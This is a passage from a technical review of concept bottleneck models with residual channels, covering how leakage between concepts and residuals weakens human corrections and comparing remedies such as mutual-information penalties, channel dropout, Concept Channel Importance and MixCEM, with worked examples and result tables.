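λ × concept loss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′).

The probe's predictions from the new activations, z′, should agree with the corrected concepts, and z′ should stay close to the old activations. The network's later layers then compute the label from z′. A correction in this design can change any of the activations, whereas in PCBM-h the residual predictor still uses the old features.

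A network that hasn't been trained to respond to such edits often responds weakly, and on the chest X-rays it didn't respond at all. Laguna and colleagues therefore trained for intervenability by fine-tuning the later layers to predict the right label from the edited activations. This needed concept labels only for a small validation set. On MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, the task was to tell whether the radiologist had found anything abnormal. Before any correction, the fine-tuned network had an AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original network, 0.801 for the PCBM and 0.765 for a jointly trained CBM. Corrections also helped it more than they helped the CBM. Training the model on the outcome of corrections thus helped far more than adding a residual, though the comparison doesn't show how PCBM-h would respond to similar training.

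### Adding the residual or concatenating it

Other designs concatenate raw features with the concepts and feed both to one label predictor. Marcou and colleagues also distinguish these hybrid CBMs from PCBM-h. If the label predictor is linear, a concatenated model also computes a sum, w·c + u·r, and correcting concept i still moves the score by wᵢ times the change. But PCBM-h fixes w before fitting the residual, while a concatenated model usually fits both together, so w can shrink as the model relies more on the residual.

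With a non-linear label predictor, concatenation has a further effect. The predictor might multiply a concept by a residual dimension, for instance, in which case correcting the concept changes nothing whenever that dimension is zero. The force of a correction then varies from input to input, and nobody can read it off the weights. An additive residual rules this out even if the concept part is itself non-linear, because the change in the score depends only on the old and new concept values. (The language model Steerling-8B also adds up its channels.)

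As a baseline, Laguna and colleagues built a concatenated model by appending concept values to a frozen network's activations. They retrained the later layers on true concepts, masking some at random so the model could handle unknown ones. Training on true concepts had seemed to help the model of Havasi and colleagues. But on the artificial data with incomplete concepts, corrections helped the concatenated model less than they helped the original network without fine-tuning. This is probably because the activations came from a network already trained to predict the label, so the later layers could predict it largely without the concepts.

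### High accuracy from meaningless concepts

A linear residual can compensate for any set of concepts, so the accuracy of PCBM-h is poor evidence that its concepts are good. Recent work finds that accuracy is similarly poor evidence of concept quality in post-hoc models without a residual.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) describe a "linearity problem" in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. If one linear layer computes the concepts from the features and another computes the label from the concepts, the two combine into a single linear layer on the features. With enough concepts, the bottleneck then removes little information, whatever the concepts are called. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, such models classified more than 85% of images correctly whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

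Tapli and colleagues inserted a non-linear step into the concept computation. With this step, accuracy was about 25 points lower with irrelevant concepts than with relevant ones, so the choice of concepts mattered. To recover some of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, they trained the label predictor to imitate a linear classifier on the raw features. This raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the classifier itself. The method avoids a residual, but they caution that the imitation might introduce leakage.

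In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the label predictor. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with real concepts, taken from an annotated image collection, a knowledge graph or a language model, did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions.

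They also explain how this is possible. Suppose the features have d dimensions but lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, so that m numbers describe them completely. Each random direction provides one linear equation in those m unknowns. With at least m directions, the label predictor can in effect solve the equations, recover the features exactly and apply the original classifier to them. The argument still holds if a reversible function such as tanh is applied to each concept value, as long as the label predictor can undo it. Real features may not lie in a flat subspace, but a related result for curved subspaces suggests that a modest number of random directions can still be enough.

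In such a model, the named units act as a residual channel, carrying the features to the label predictor regardless of what the units are called. Correcting a unit replaces a number needed to reconstruct the features with a value that fits the unit's name, so there is no reason to expect the decision to improve.

To measure the problem, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects whose true shape, colour and texture they knew. They compared each model's own label predictor with an ideal one that applies the correct rule for assigning concepts to one of 36 classes. When a PCBM had learned its concepts from images that looked very different from the task's, its own label predictor scored 100% and the ideal one 21%. The concept part recognised concepts with 98% accuracy in the images it had learned from but only 77% in the task's images. In another type of post-hoc model,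 which took its concept labels from an automatic object detector, the model's own predictor scored 100% and the ideal one 4%, close to the roughly 3% expected from guessing.

Random labelling errors did much less damage than CLIP's errors. Concept accuracy was still 98% when a quarter of the concept labels were flipped at random, because the errors averaged out. It was 56% with labels from CLIP, because CLIP's mistakes were systematic and the model learned them along with the concepts.

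These findings also apply to attempts to make the residual unnecessary. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) extract concepts from the backbone, have a language model name and filter them, and keep a set that reconstructs the features well. They then write each image's features as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors plus a remainder, and discard the remainder before predicting the label. Across 11 datasets, this averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on the full features. No unnamed channel reaches the label predictor, an advantage over PCBM-h. But random directions can also preserve the features well enough for high accuracy, so the small gap does not show that the names describe the vectors correctly. Testing the names requires comparing the concept values with true concept labels on the task's own images, or giving those values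 to a label predictor trained on true concepts.

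## Penalties on information shared by concepts and residual

Fixing the concept weights before fitting a residual protects them, but the residual can still duplicate the concepts. A more direct remedy is to discourage the residual from sharing information with the concepts during training. In a 2023 benchmark, Zabounidis and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on bird photographs, CIFAR-100 and knee X-rays.

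### Semi-independent training

Their models start from a pretrained image network whose last layer splits into a concept part and a residual part. The label predictor has one layer for the bird and CIFAR-100 data and three for the knee data. They trained residuals of 1 to 64 dimensions, doubling the size each time.

In their semi-independent training scheme, the label predictor receives the true concepts and the residual that the network computes from the image. The task loss adjusts the label predictor and the residual, but its gradient doesn't pass through the concept layer. The task loss therefore cannot add extra information to the concept units, so the main kind of leakage left to study is the overlap between concepts and residual.

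Training the label predictor on true concepts, as in the model of Havasi and colleagues, already discourages it from using copies of those concepts in the residual, but only if the network makes some mistakes on its training images.

### Whitening and a covariance penalty

One remedy changes the architecture. It joins the concept values and the residual into one vector v and "whitens" it:

v′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (v − μ).

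Here μ is the average of v over a batch of images, and D and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of v. After whitening, every entry of v′ has variance 1 and no two entries are correlated. Iterative normalisation approximates this in T small steps. With T = 2 some correlation remains, but a larger T can make training unstable. Whitening also removes correlations among the concepts, including real ones such as the correlation between black wings and a black tail.

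A second remedy adds a penalty to the loss. If C holds the concept values for a batch of b images and R holds their residuals, the penalty is

L = Σ (Cov_ij)² over all i ≠ j, where Cov = CᵀR / b.

This formula doesn't subtract the averages, so Cov is a true covariance only if the concepts or the residuals already average zero. The sum also leaves out the entries with i = j, which exempts concept 1 paired with residual dimension 1, concept 2 with dimension 2, and so on. Leaving them out would make sense if the matrix compared variables with themselves, because those entries would be variances, but here the rows are concepts and the columns are residual dimensions.

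If the code follows the printed formula, residual dimension i can copy concept i without a direct penalty. Each CIFAR-100 image has exactly one superclass, so two different superclass values are never both 1, and their product is always 0. A residual that copied all 20 superclasses in order would therefore have a penalty of zero.

### Why zero correlation is not enough

Even a corrected formula would detect only linear relationships. Suppose that two independent concepts, c₁ and c₂, are each present half the time, and that the residual is their XOR:

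| c₁ | c₂ | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. Only one has c₁ and r both equal to 1, so the average of c₁r is 1/4. The averages of c₁ and r are both 1/2, so their product is also 1/4 and the covariance is zero. The same holds for c₂. Yet the two concepts together determine r, so the mutual information between r and the pair is 1 bit, the most that a binary variable can have.

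If the residual r and the label both equal the XOR of concepts c₁ and c₂, a linear label predictor has to use r. Correcting c₁ then doesn't change the prediction, because r keeps its old value. Measuring mutual information between r and one concept at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, since r is independent of each concept on its own.

Something similar is possible on CIFAR-100. A residual could give each of the 100 classes its own vector, with the five vectors in every superclass averaging to zero. The average residual is then the same for every superclass, so every covariance is zero. But the 100 vectors can still be distinct, so the label predictor can identify the class from the residual alone.

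### The mutual-information penalty

The third remedy penalises the mutual information between the whole concept vector c and the whole residual r, which is zero only if c and r are independent. Computing it exactly would require the full probability distribution of both, so Zabounidis and colleagues use an estimate, CLUB (contrastive log-ratio upper bound).

CLUB needs a helper network q(r | c), which learns to predict the residual from the concepts. Training it minimises

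−E[log q(r | c)], with c and r from the same image.

The main model is trained to minimise its usual losses plus a multiple of

E[log q(r | c)] − E[log q(r | c′)],

where c′ comes from a randomly chosen image. The difference is large when an image's own concepts predict its residual much better than another image's concepts do. If q equals the true conditional distribution, this difference is never smaller than the true mutual information, which is why it is called an upper bound.

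In the XOR example, the penalty depends on whether the helper can represent XOR. Suppose the helper q predicts a bell curve of fixed width around a best guess for r. The penalty is proportional to how much its squared error grows when the concepts come from a random image instead of the right one. A helper that can represent XOR has an error of 0 with the right concepts and an average of 0.5 with random ones, so the penalty is positive. A linear helper can do no better than always guess 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 in both cases. The penalty is then zero even though the concepts determine the residual.

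### Three swap tests

To find out what the trained models rely on, Zabounidis and colleagues replace one part of the label predictor's input at a time:

- **True concepts.** They replace the predicted concepts with the true ones, as in an ordinary correction of every concept.
- **Random concepts.** They replace the predicted concepts with those the model predicted for another, randomly chosen image. If accuracy barely changes, the decision hardly depends on the concepts.
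- **Random residual.** They keep the predicted concepts but substitute an arbitrary residual. If accuracy collapses, the decision depends heavily on the residual.

The results should be read differently depending on whether the concept set is complete. If it is complete, a model that uses the concepts properly should do badly with random concepts but lose little accuracy with a random residual. If it is incomplete, the model should lose accuracy in both cases, because it needs both the concepts and the residual.

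### Results with complete concepts

The table shows accuracy on the bird dataset with species-level labels and on the knee X-rays.

| Dataset | Model | Unaided | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | No residual | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| Birds | Residual, no penalty | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Birds | Covariance penalty | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
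| Birds | Whitening | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Birds | Mutual-information penalty | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Knees | No residual | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.39 | – |
| Knees | Residual, no penalty | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knees | Covariance penalty | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Knees | Whitening | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Knees | Mutual-information penalty | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

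Without a penalty, the bird model bases its decisions almost entirely on the residual. Giving it another bird's concepts lowers accuracy only from 0.79 to 0.75, while giving it a random residual lowers accuracy to 0.04. Yet correcting the concepts to their true values raises accuracy to 0.93, so someone who tested only such corrections would think that the model used its concepts well.

Both results can hold in the same model. For most photographs, the residual probably gives the right species such a high score that using another bird's concepts can't change the prediction. In harder cases, where the residual gives no species a clear lead, the true concepts can determine the prediction.

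When the bird models receive true concepts, whitening and the mutual-information penalty both give an accuracy of 0.96. With random concepts, the whitened model still scores 0.60, while the model trained with the mutual-information penalty scores only 0.19, so its decisions depend far more on the concepts. They still depend on the residual too, since a random residual cuts that model's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.44.

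On the knee data, the mutual-information model's predictions barely depend on its residual. It scores 0.67 without intervention and 0.66 when the residual is replaced with a random one. But a plain CBM scores 0.69, and it also does slightly better when both models are given the true concepts. When the concepts are complete, the penalty mostly turns the hybrid back into a plain CBM, so leaving out the residual would have been simpler.

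With true concepts, the models with no penalty or only the covariance penalty became steadily less accurate as the size of the residual increased, while the other two stayed about as accurate.

### Results with incomplete concepts

CIFAR-100, with superclasses as concepts, is a fairer test because the model needs a residual. The table also includes the bird images with their original, noisy per-image labels.

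| Dataset | Model | Unaided | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No residual | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual, no penalty | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Covariance penalty | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Whitening | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual-information penalty | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
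| Noisy birds | No residual | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.02 | – |
| Noisy birds | Residual, no penalty | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Noisy birds | Covariance penalty | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Noisy birds | Whitening | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Noisy birds | Mutual-information penalty | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The mutual-information penalty succeeds most clearly on CIFAR-100. Accuracy without intervention stays at 0.60, but the gain from supplying the true superclass nearly doubles, from 12 points to 23. With a random residual, the model scores 0.11, the same as the plain CBM, as expected if the residual only helped to choose a class within the superclass.

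The concepts and the residual still share a little information. When the model is given a random superclass, its accuracy on the 100 classes is 8%. If the residual held no information about the superclass, that accuracy could be at most 5%, because the model could predict the right one of the 20 superclasses no more than 5% of the time.

The two linear methods barely helped here. Their accuracy with random concepts was 0.59, the same as with no penalty, and whitening even reduced the benefit of true concepts. Class vectors that average to zero within each superclass would explain this, but Zabounidis and colleagues did not check for them. Models with no penalty or the covariance penalty benefited most from true concepts at a residual size of about two, while the mutual-information model kept improving as its residual grew.

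Making a model depend more on its concepts helps only if the concepts are good. On the bird dataset with noisy concept labels, the mutual-information penalty made the model worse, both without intervention and when the dataset's "true" concepts replaced the predicted ones. The crowdworkers' labels are unreliable but still correlate with the species. To become independent of them, the residual must lose some of the photograph's information about, say, wing colour, and the label predictor must get that information from the noisy concepts instead.

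### How far to trust the estimates

Zabounidis and colleagues tested whether measuring the shared information could replace the swap tests. They applied CLUB to the finished models and compared its estimates with accuracy under true concepts. They report r², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains.

On CIFAR-100, with residuals of 4 to 32 dimensions, r² was between 0.56 and 0.88 for mutual information and never above 0.13 for correlation. Mutual information was also the better predictor on the knee dataset at every residual size except the smallest, but correlation was the better predictor on the bird dataset at five of the seven sizes. The CIFAR-100 result may also be largely due to a single method, since the models trained to minimise the CLUB estimate were also the ones that responded best to true concepts.

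Information is generally hard to estimate with trained networks. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a related estimate on artificial data whose leakage they controlled. They trained one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and the predicted concepts. The estimated leakage is how much better the second classifier predicts the label than the first.

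The estimate fell in nearly all their set-ups as they reduced the leakage, but the size of the drop depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable. A few estimates were negative, which true mutual information cannot be. CLUB measures a different quantity, but it also depends on how well a helper network learns.

The group later reported better results for the penalty. In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) tested a mutual-information method on the same three sources of images, plus the CelebA faces and a set of animal photographs. Ordinary residuals again overlapped heavily with the concepts. Reducing the overlap made the models rely more on their concepts and respond more robustly to corrections, without reducing accuracy. In 2023 the penalty had lowered accuracy by three points on both versions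 of the bird data and five on the knee data, so that loss may have come partly from how the researchers implemented or tuned the penalty.

### When independence is affordable

CIFAR-100 suits an independence penalty unusually well. If the five classes in each superclass are numbered from 1 to 5, a lion might be number 3 among the large carnivores and a rose number 3 among the flowers. Because all classes are equally common, this number is independent of the superclass, yet the two together identify the class. A residual that encodes the number can therefore be independent of the concepts and still supply all 2.3 missing bits. Even a linear label predictor can combine them by adding a score for the superclass to a score for the number.

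The information missing from the concepts is rarely independent of them. In a made-up version of the cancer example, the concept is whether a tumour is high-grade, and the treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread. Half of all tumours are high-grade, and 90% of high-grade tumours have spread, compared with 10% of low-grade ones. A residual that records only whether the cancer has spread shares about 0.53 bits with the grade, so the penalty would discourage it.

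A residual could still be independent of the grade if it recorded whether the tumour is *unusual* for its grade, meaning a low-grade tumour that has spread or a high-grade one that hasn't. In either grade, 10% of tumours are unusual, so the residual contains no information about the grade. Grade and residual together determine spread, but the rule that combines them is XOR, so a linear label predictor gets at most 95% of cases right. It could get all of them right if the residual recorded spread directly.

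The independent code can also make corrections harmful. Suppose the model mistakes a high-grade tumour that has spread for a low-grade one, and the residual reflects the same mistake by recording "unusual", because low-grade tumours seldom spread. A label predictor that can handle XOR combines "low-grade" with "unusual" and correctly predicts that the cancer has spread. If a doctor then corrects the grade to high, the residual stays the same, and the predictor combines "high-grade" with "unusual" and wrongly predicts that the cancer has not spread.

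Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that this kind of harm can occur even when a model comes close to meeting two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed. One is that the residual contains the task information the concepts lack. The other is that the information each concept adds about the label stays in that concept's own unit. For any concept error rate p below one half, they construct a case that meets the second condition exactly and misses the first by only

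h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Replacing the predicted concept with the true one still increases the expected squared error, by as much as one likes. The conditions describe what the representations contain, while the harm comes from how the label predictor responds when one part changes and the other doesn't.

Making the residual independent of the concepts is therefore a questionable goal in itself. Debot and Marra argue that independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for decisions to rest on the concepts. Marcou and colleagues want some dependence, so that the residual can change when someone corrects a concept.

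### Minimal CBMs: a penalty on the concept units

Almudévar and colleagues instead apply their penalty to the concept units, in a design they call the minimal CBM. They want each unit Z_j to provide no information about the input beyond its concept C_j.

They assign each yes-or-no concept a fixed target, +3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. The network computes a value f_j(x) for the unit and adds random noise with variance 1. The penalty measures the divergence between this noisy value and a bell curve of the same width around the target, which comes down to the squared distance

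(f_j(x) − target_j)².

Any variation among images with the same concept value increases the penalty, so the unit has little room to encode anything besides the concept. The penalty has weight γ. To correct a concept, a user sets the unit to its target, without the percentile rule that ordinary CBMs with logits need.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some attributes out of the concept set and training classifiers to predict them. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about these attributes the units remove beyond what the true concepts reveal, followed by task accuracy, both in percent. MPI3D is the set of robot-arm images, and CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

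| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Birds leakage | Birds accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7 | 46.0 | 18.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On MPI3D, a strong penalty removes the leakage entirely, and accuracy falls to about the level that yes-or-no concepts allow. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removes very little leakage, and the researchers acknowledge that varied images make complete removal difficult. The model still predicts the named concepts well. Even with high γ, average concept accuracy on the bird dataset falls only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

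Corrections also became more effective. In some ordinary CBMs, errors increased when many concepts were corrected. Minimal CBMs with low or medium γ gained the most from corrections on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On a dataset of animal photographs where every model leaked little information, corrections helped all the models about equally.

A minimal CBM has no residual, so it can't replace the information that its penalty removes. As future work, Almudévar and colleagues propose adding one extra latent variable for the missing task information. The penalty on the concept units would not stop that variable from copying the concepts, so the model would still need a way to control its residual.

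## Switching the residual off at random during training

In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) randomly switch off the whole residual while training a family of models called CREAM (Concept REAsoning Models). Because the residual is sometimes missing, the label predictor can't depend on it entirely and also learns to decide from the concepts alone. Unlike the mutual-information penalty, this method needs no helper network and doesn't require the residual to be independent of the concepts.

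### The residual in CREAM

In CREAM, a frozen backbone turns the image into features, and a linear layer called the splitter divides them into one part for the concepts and one for the residual. Experts specify which concepts are related and which matter for each label. CREAM builds these relationships into its connections and cuts the paths that the experts don't want, such as those between concepts that exclude each other.

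The residual has one value per class, as an ordinary classifier's output does, so it can make a complete prediction on its own. A ten-class task needs only ten values for this, compared with the 1,680 free dimensions of the 2022 hybrid. The splitter doesn't prevent the two parts from overlapping, because both can use the same features, so any restraint on the residual has to come from the training.

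With probability p, training drops all the residual values at once. After training the residual stays on, and corrections don't change it.

### What channel dropout secures

Averaged over the random drops, the task loss is

(1 − p) × L_full + p × L_concept,

where L_full is the loss with the residual on and L_concept is the loss with it off. Dividing by 1 − p doesn't change which model is best and gives

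L_full + (p / (1 − p)) × L_concept.

Channel dropout therefore amounts to adding a second loss for concept-only mode. Its weight is 1 when p is 0.5, 9 when p is 0.9 and 99 when p is 0.99.

Losses of this kind are never negative, so the concept-only loss can't exceed the averaged loss divided by p, the probability of switching the residual off. If training makes the averaged loss low, the model must work reasonably well in concept-only mode, at least on the training data. Training an ordinary hybrid doesn't guarantee this, as the random-residual tests by Zabounidis and colleagues showed.

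Channel dropout also deals with the simplest form of copying. In the earlier made-up example with m copies of one concept, the weights had to add up to 1, and the named concept got only 1/(m + 1). If training sometimes drops the copies, the named concept has to produce the right score without them, so its weight must be 1. The copies' weights must then add up to 0, and the smallest-norm solution sets each of them to 0. A correction therefore regains its full effect for any p above zero. Unlike training on true concepts, channel dropout gives this result even if the concept predictor makes no mistakes on the training images.

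However, this depends on the score having a fixed target. Classifiers usually learn with the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the score for the right answer grows. Suppose that a positive score means yes, and that the concept part contributes +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The residual contributes +3 or −3 to match the predicted concept, and 0 when training drops it. If the concept prediction is right, the classifier answers correctly with or without the residual, but the loss is 0.31 without it and 0.02 with it. The residual therefore lowers the training loss even though it only repeats the concept.

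If the model misses a concept that is present, the scores are the same as in the PCBM-h example, so correcting the concept changes the answer in concept-only mode but not with the residual on, which is how people use the model.

A higher dropout rate p makes the concept-only loss count for more, which encourages larger weights on the concepts, so corrections should affect the prediction more. In the correction curves that Kalampalikis and colleagues plotted at several dropout rates, corrections did help more at higher rates. But no value of p below 1 guarantees that a corrected concept outweighs a residual that favors a different prediction.

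### Concept Channel Importance

Kalampalikis and colleagues define Concept Channel Importance (CCI) to measure how much a trained model uses its concepts. CCI treats the concepts as one group of inputs and the residual as another, and divides the model's performance between them using Shapley values. In cooperative game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds to a team over all the orders in which the players could join.

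With two groups there are only two orders. Let v(C) be the performance with the concepts alone, v(R) with the residual alone and v(CR) with both, all measured relative to having neither. The concepts' Shapley value is

φ_C = ½ [v(C) + v(CR) − v(R)].

The residual's value, φ_R, has the same form with C and R exchanged. The two add up to v(CR), and the importance of the concepts is their share,

CCI = φ_C / (φ_C + φ_R).

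Suppose that performance is 0 with neither group, 0.57 with the concepts, 0.90 with the residual and 0.92 with both. The concepts add 0.57 when included first and 0.02 when included after the residual, and their Shapley value is the average, 0.295. The residual adds 0.90 when included first and 0.35 when included second, which averages 0.625. CCI is 0.295 / 0.92, or 0.32, so the residual accounts for about two thirds of the performance.

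Kalampalikis and colleagues use 0.5 as the threshold above which a model relies mainly on its concepts. The formulas make this threshold simpler than it looks. Subtracting one Shapley value from the other gives

φ_C − φ_R = v(C) − v(R),

so CCI is above 0.5 exactly when the concepts alone do better than the residual alone. Performance with both groups affects how far CCI is from 0.5 but not which side it falls on.

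A model can therefore pass the test while the residual still determines many of its decisions. If the concepts alone reach an accuracy of 0.70, the residual alone 0.65 and both together 0.95, CCI is 0.53. Yet adding the residual changes the answer for at least a quarter of the inputs, since accuracy could not otherwise rise from 0.70 to 0.95. Debot and Marra, who directly penalise the residual's effect on predictions, also consider maximising concept use a weaker criterion than minimising reliance on the residual.

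The result also depends on what replaces a missing group. CCI builds on SAGE, which fills in missing inputs with many alternative values and averages the predictions. Kalampalikis and colleagues also ran a permutation test, which shuffles one group's values among the examples and measures how much performance falls. By that test, a model needed more dropout than it did by CCI before its concepts mattered more than its residual.

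The averaging probably explains the disagreement. If both methods filled in missing values the same way, they would always agree on which group matters more, because both comparisons reduce to v(C) against v(R). But a shuffled residual belongs to another image and may strongly favor the wrong class, while averaging over many residuals weakens that effect. The permutation test more closely resembles a correction, where a true concept value is often combined with a residual that still reflects the model's mistake.

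### High accuracy at extreme dropout rates

FashionMNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. On a version with an incomplete concept set, CREAM classified 57.1% of the images correctly without a residual and 92.4% with one, close to the 92.7% reached by an unrestricted network. The true concepts alone allow only 60% accuracy, as expected if they sort the ten equally common classes into six groups.

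Accuracy also held up on the bird dataset when Kalampalikis and colleagues removed named concepts. More surprisingly, it held up at dropout rates close to 1. They tried rates up to 0.99, at which the residual is present for only one training image in a hundred.

On the incomplete FashionMNIST task, the model still needs its residual for many images. Concept-only mode gets about 57% of the images right and the full model gets 92%, so the residual must change the answer for at least 35% of them, whatever the dropout rate was.

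The loss explains why the model stays accurate when p is high. The part of the network that computes the residual affects only L_full, because L_concept is the loss with the residual off. Raising p scales down that part's gradient but doesn't change which residual is best for a given label predictor. At p = 0.99, each pass through FashionMNIST's 60,000 training images still includes about 600 examples with the residual on. The features come from a frozen, pretrained backbone and may already separate the classes well, so a linear layer may not need many more examples.

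The dropout rate p controls how well the concepts work without the residual, and has much less influence on how much the residual contributes when it is on. At p = 1, the residual would never be trained, and the model would be a plain CBM. Just below 1, the label predictor is fitted almost entirely to the concepts, while the residual learns to correct the remaining errors. This resembles PCBM-h and has the same weakness, since a large residual can still outweigh a concept that keeps its full weight.

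A model trained with channel dropout works with or without the residual, so the user can choose between the two. Someone who has corrected several concepts and distrusts the residual can switch it off, though this lowers accuracy if the concept set is incomplete. Channel dropout doesn't provide a rule for when to do so.

### Leakage poisoning

One good reason to switch the residual off is that the input differs from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied corrections on such inputs in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. Their example is a noisy X-ray that a specialist can still read. Corrections should be most useful on these inputs because the model may get many of the concepts wrong.

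In a plain CBM, correcting a concept sets its unit to a fixed value, whatever the image. Once a person has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same input for a noisy image as for a clean one. But a residual is still computed from the noisy image after every correction, and may take values that never occurred in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the resulting damage leakage poisoning.

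In their CIFAR-10 tests, salt-and-pepper noise set at most 10% of the pixel values, scattered across the image, to black or white. With all concepts corrected, a plain CBM classified 89.3% of both clean and noisy images correctly. The 2022 concept embedding model (CEM) classified 90.6% of the clean images correctly but only 75.3% of the noisy ones. It computes its two vectors for each concept from the image, so they can carry extra information, which remains after a correction selects one of them.

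Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard, bounded intervenability. After someone corrects a set of concepts S, the model's accuracy on any kind of input should be at least

E[P(y | c_S)],

the average probability that the corrected concepts c_S give to the true label y in the original data. In the X-ray example, a model with corrected concepts shouldn't do worse than one that ignored the X-ray and used only those concepts. A poisoned residual can push a model below this level, and then the image does more harm than good.

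### How MixCEM limits its residual

Their own design, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), tries to use the residual on familiar inputs and suppress it on unfamiliar ones. Each concept has two global vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every image. The model also computes two residual vectors for each concept from the backbone's features. The vector for "present" is

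c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p̂)) × r⁺(x),

where c̄⁺ is the global vector, r⁺(x) the residual vector and p̂ the predicted probability that the concept is present. The vector for "absent", c⁻, has the same form. H is the entropy of the prediction in bits, which is 1 when p̂ is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. At p̂ = 0.99 about 92% of the residual gets through, at 0.9 about 53%, and at 0.5 none.

The label predictor receives a mixture of the two vectors for each concept,

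ĉ = p̂ × c⁺ + (1 − p̂) × c⁻.

To correct a concept, a person sets p̂ to 1 or 0 in the last formula, which selects one of the two vectors. The gate still uses the model's own uncertainty. If it used the corrected value, the entropy would be 0 and the correction would let the whole residual through.

The gate relies on concept predictions being less certain for unfamiliar images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw this on the bird photographs, where noise raised the entropy of the predictions. They also calibrate the probabilities after training, rescaling each concept's logit to match the observed frequencies on validation data. But the validation images come from the original distribution, and the network can still be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, which leaves the gate open.

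MixCEM uses dropout as a second safeguard, but applies it differently from CREAM. It drops each concept's residual separately, including at test time, when it averages the predictions from 50 random selections. With 22 concepts and a drop rate of 0.5, all the residuals would be off together less than once in four million draws, so dropout alone would give concept-only mode almost no training.

A separate term in the loss provides that training:

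task loss + λ_c × concept loss + λ_p × task loss with global vectors only.

The last part removes every residual and chooses the global vectors using the true concepts. It plays the role that p / (1 − p) × L_concept plays in channel dropout, but it applies to every training example and uses true concepts instead of predicted ones. (Training also includes random corrections, which replace each prediction with the true value a quarter of the time.)

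This term seems very important. Corrections still worked well with λ_c at zero, as long as λ_p was above zero, and the random corrections helped MixCEM much less than they had helped CEMs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the loss penalising every mistake the model would make with all its concepts corrected and no residual. It is therefore hard to credit the dropout or the gate with the results that follow.

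### Results on clean and shifted images

The table shows percent accuracy on clean images without corrections. The animal dataset, Animals with Attributes 2, has 50 species and 85 concepts. The incomplete version keeps nine of those concepts.

| Model | Birds, complete | Birds, incomplete | Animals, complete | Animals, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
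| Plain CBM | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7 | 72.1 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| CEM | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| MixCEM | 76.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

The plain CBM loses 11 to 15 points when most of the concepts are missing. The other concept models lose at most 2.3 points, and the hybrid gains slightly on the animals. MixCEM limits its residual, but here it scores at most about 1.5 points below the CEM.

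On noisy images, the differences between the models appear once people start correcting concepts. In the incomplete animal task, noise reduced MixCEM's accuracy from 88.7% to 16.7%. Correcting all nine concepts raised it to 83.7%, compared with 98.0% on clean images. MixCEM's lead in this task reached about 48 points over the CEM and about 41 points over IntCEM, a version of the CEM trained specifically to respond to corrections.

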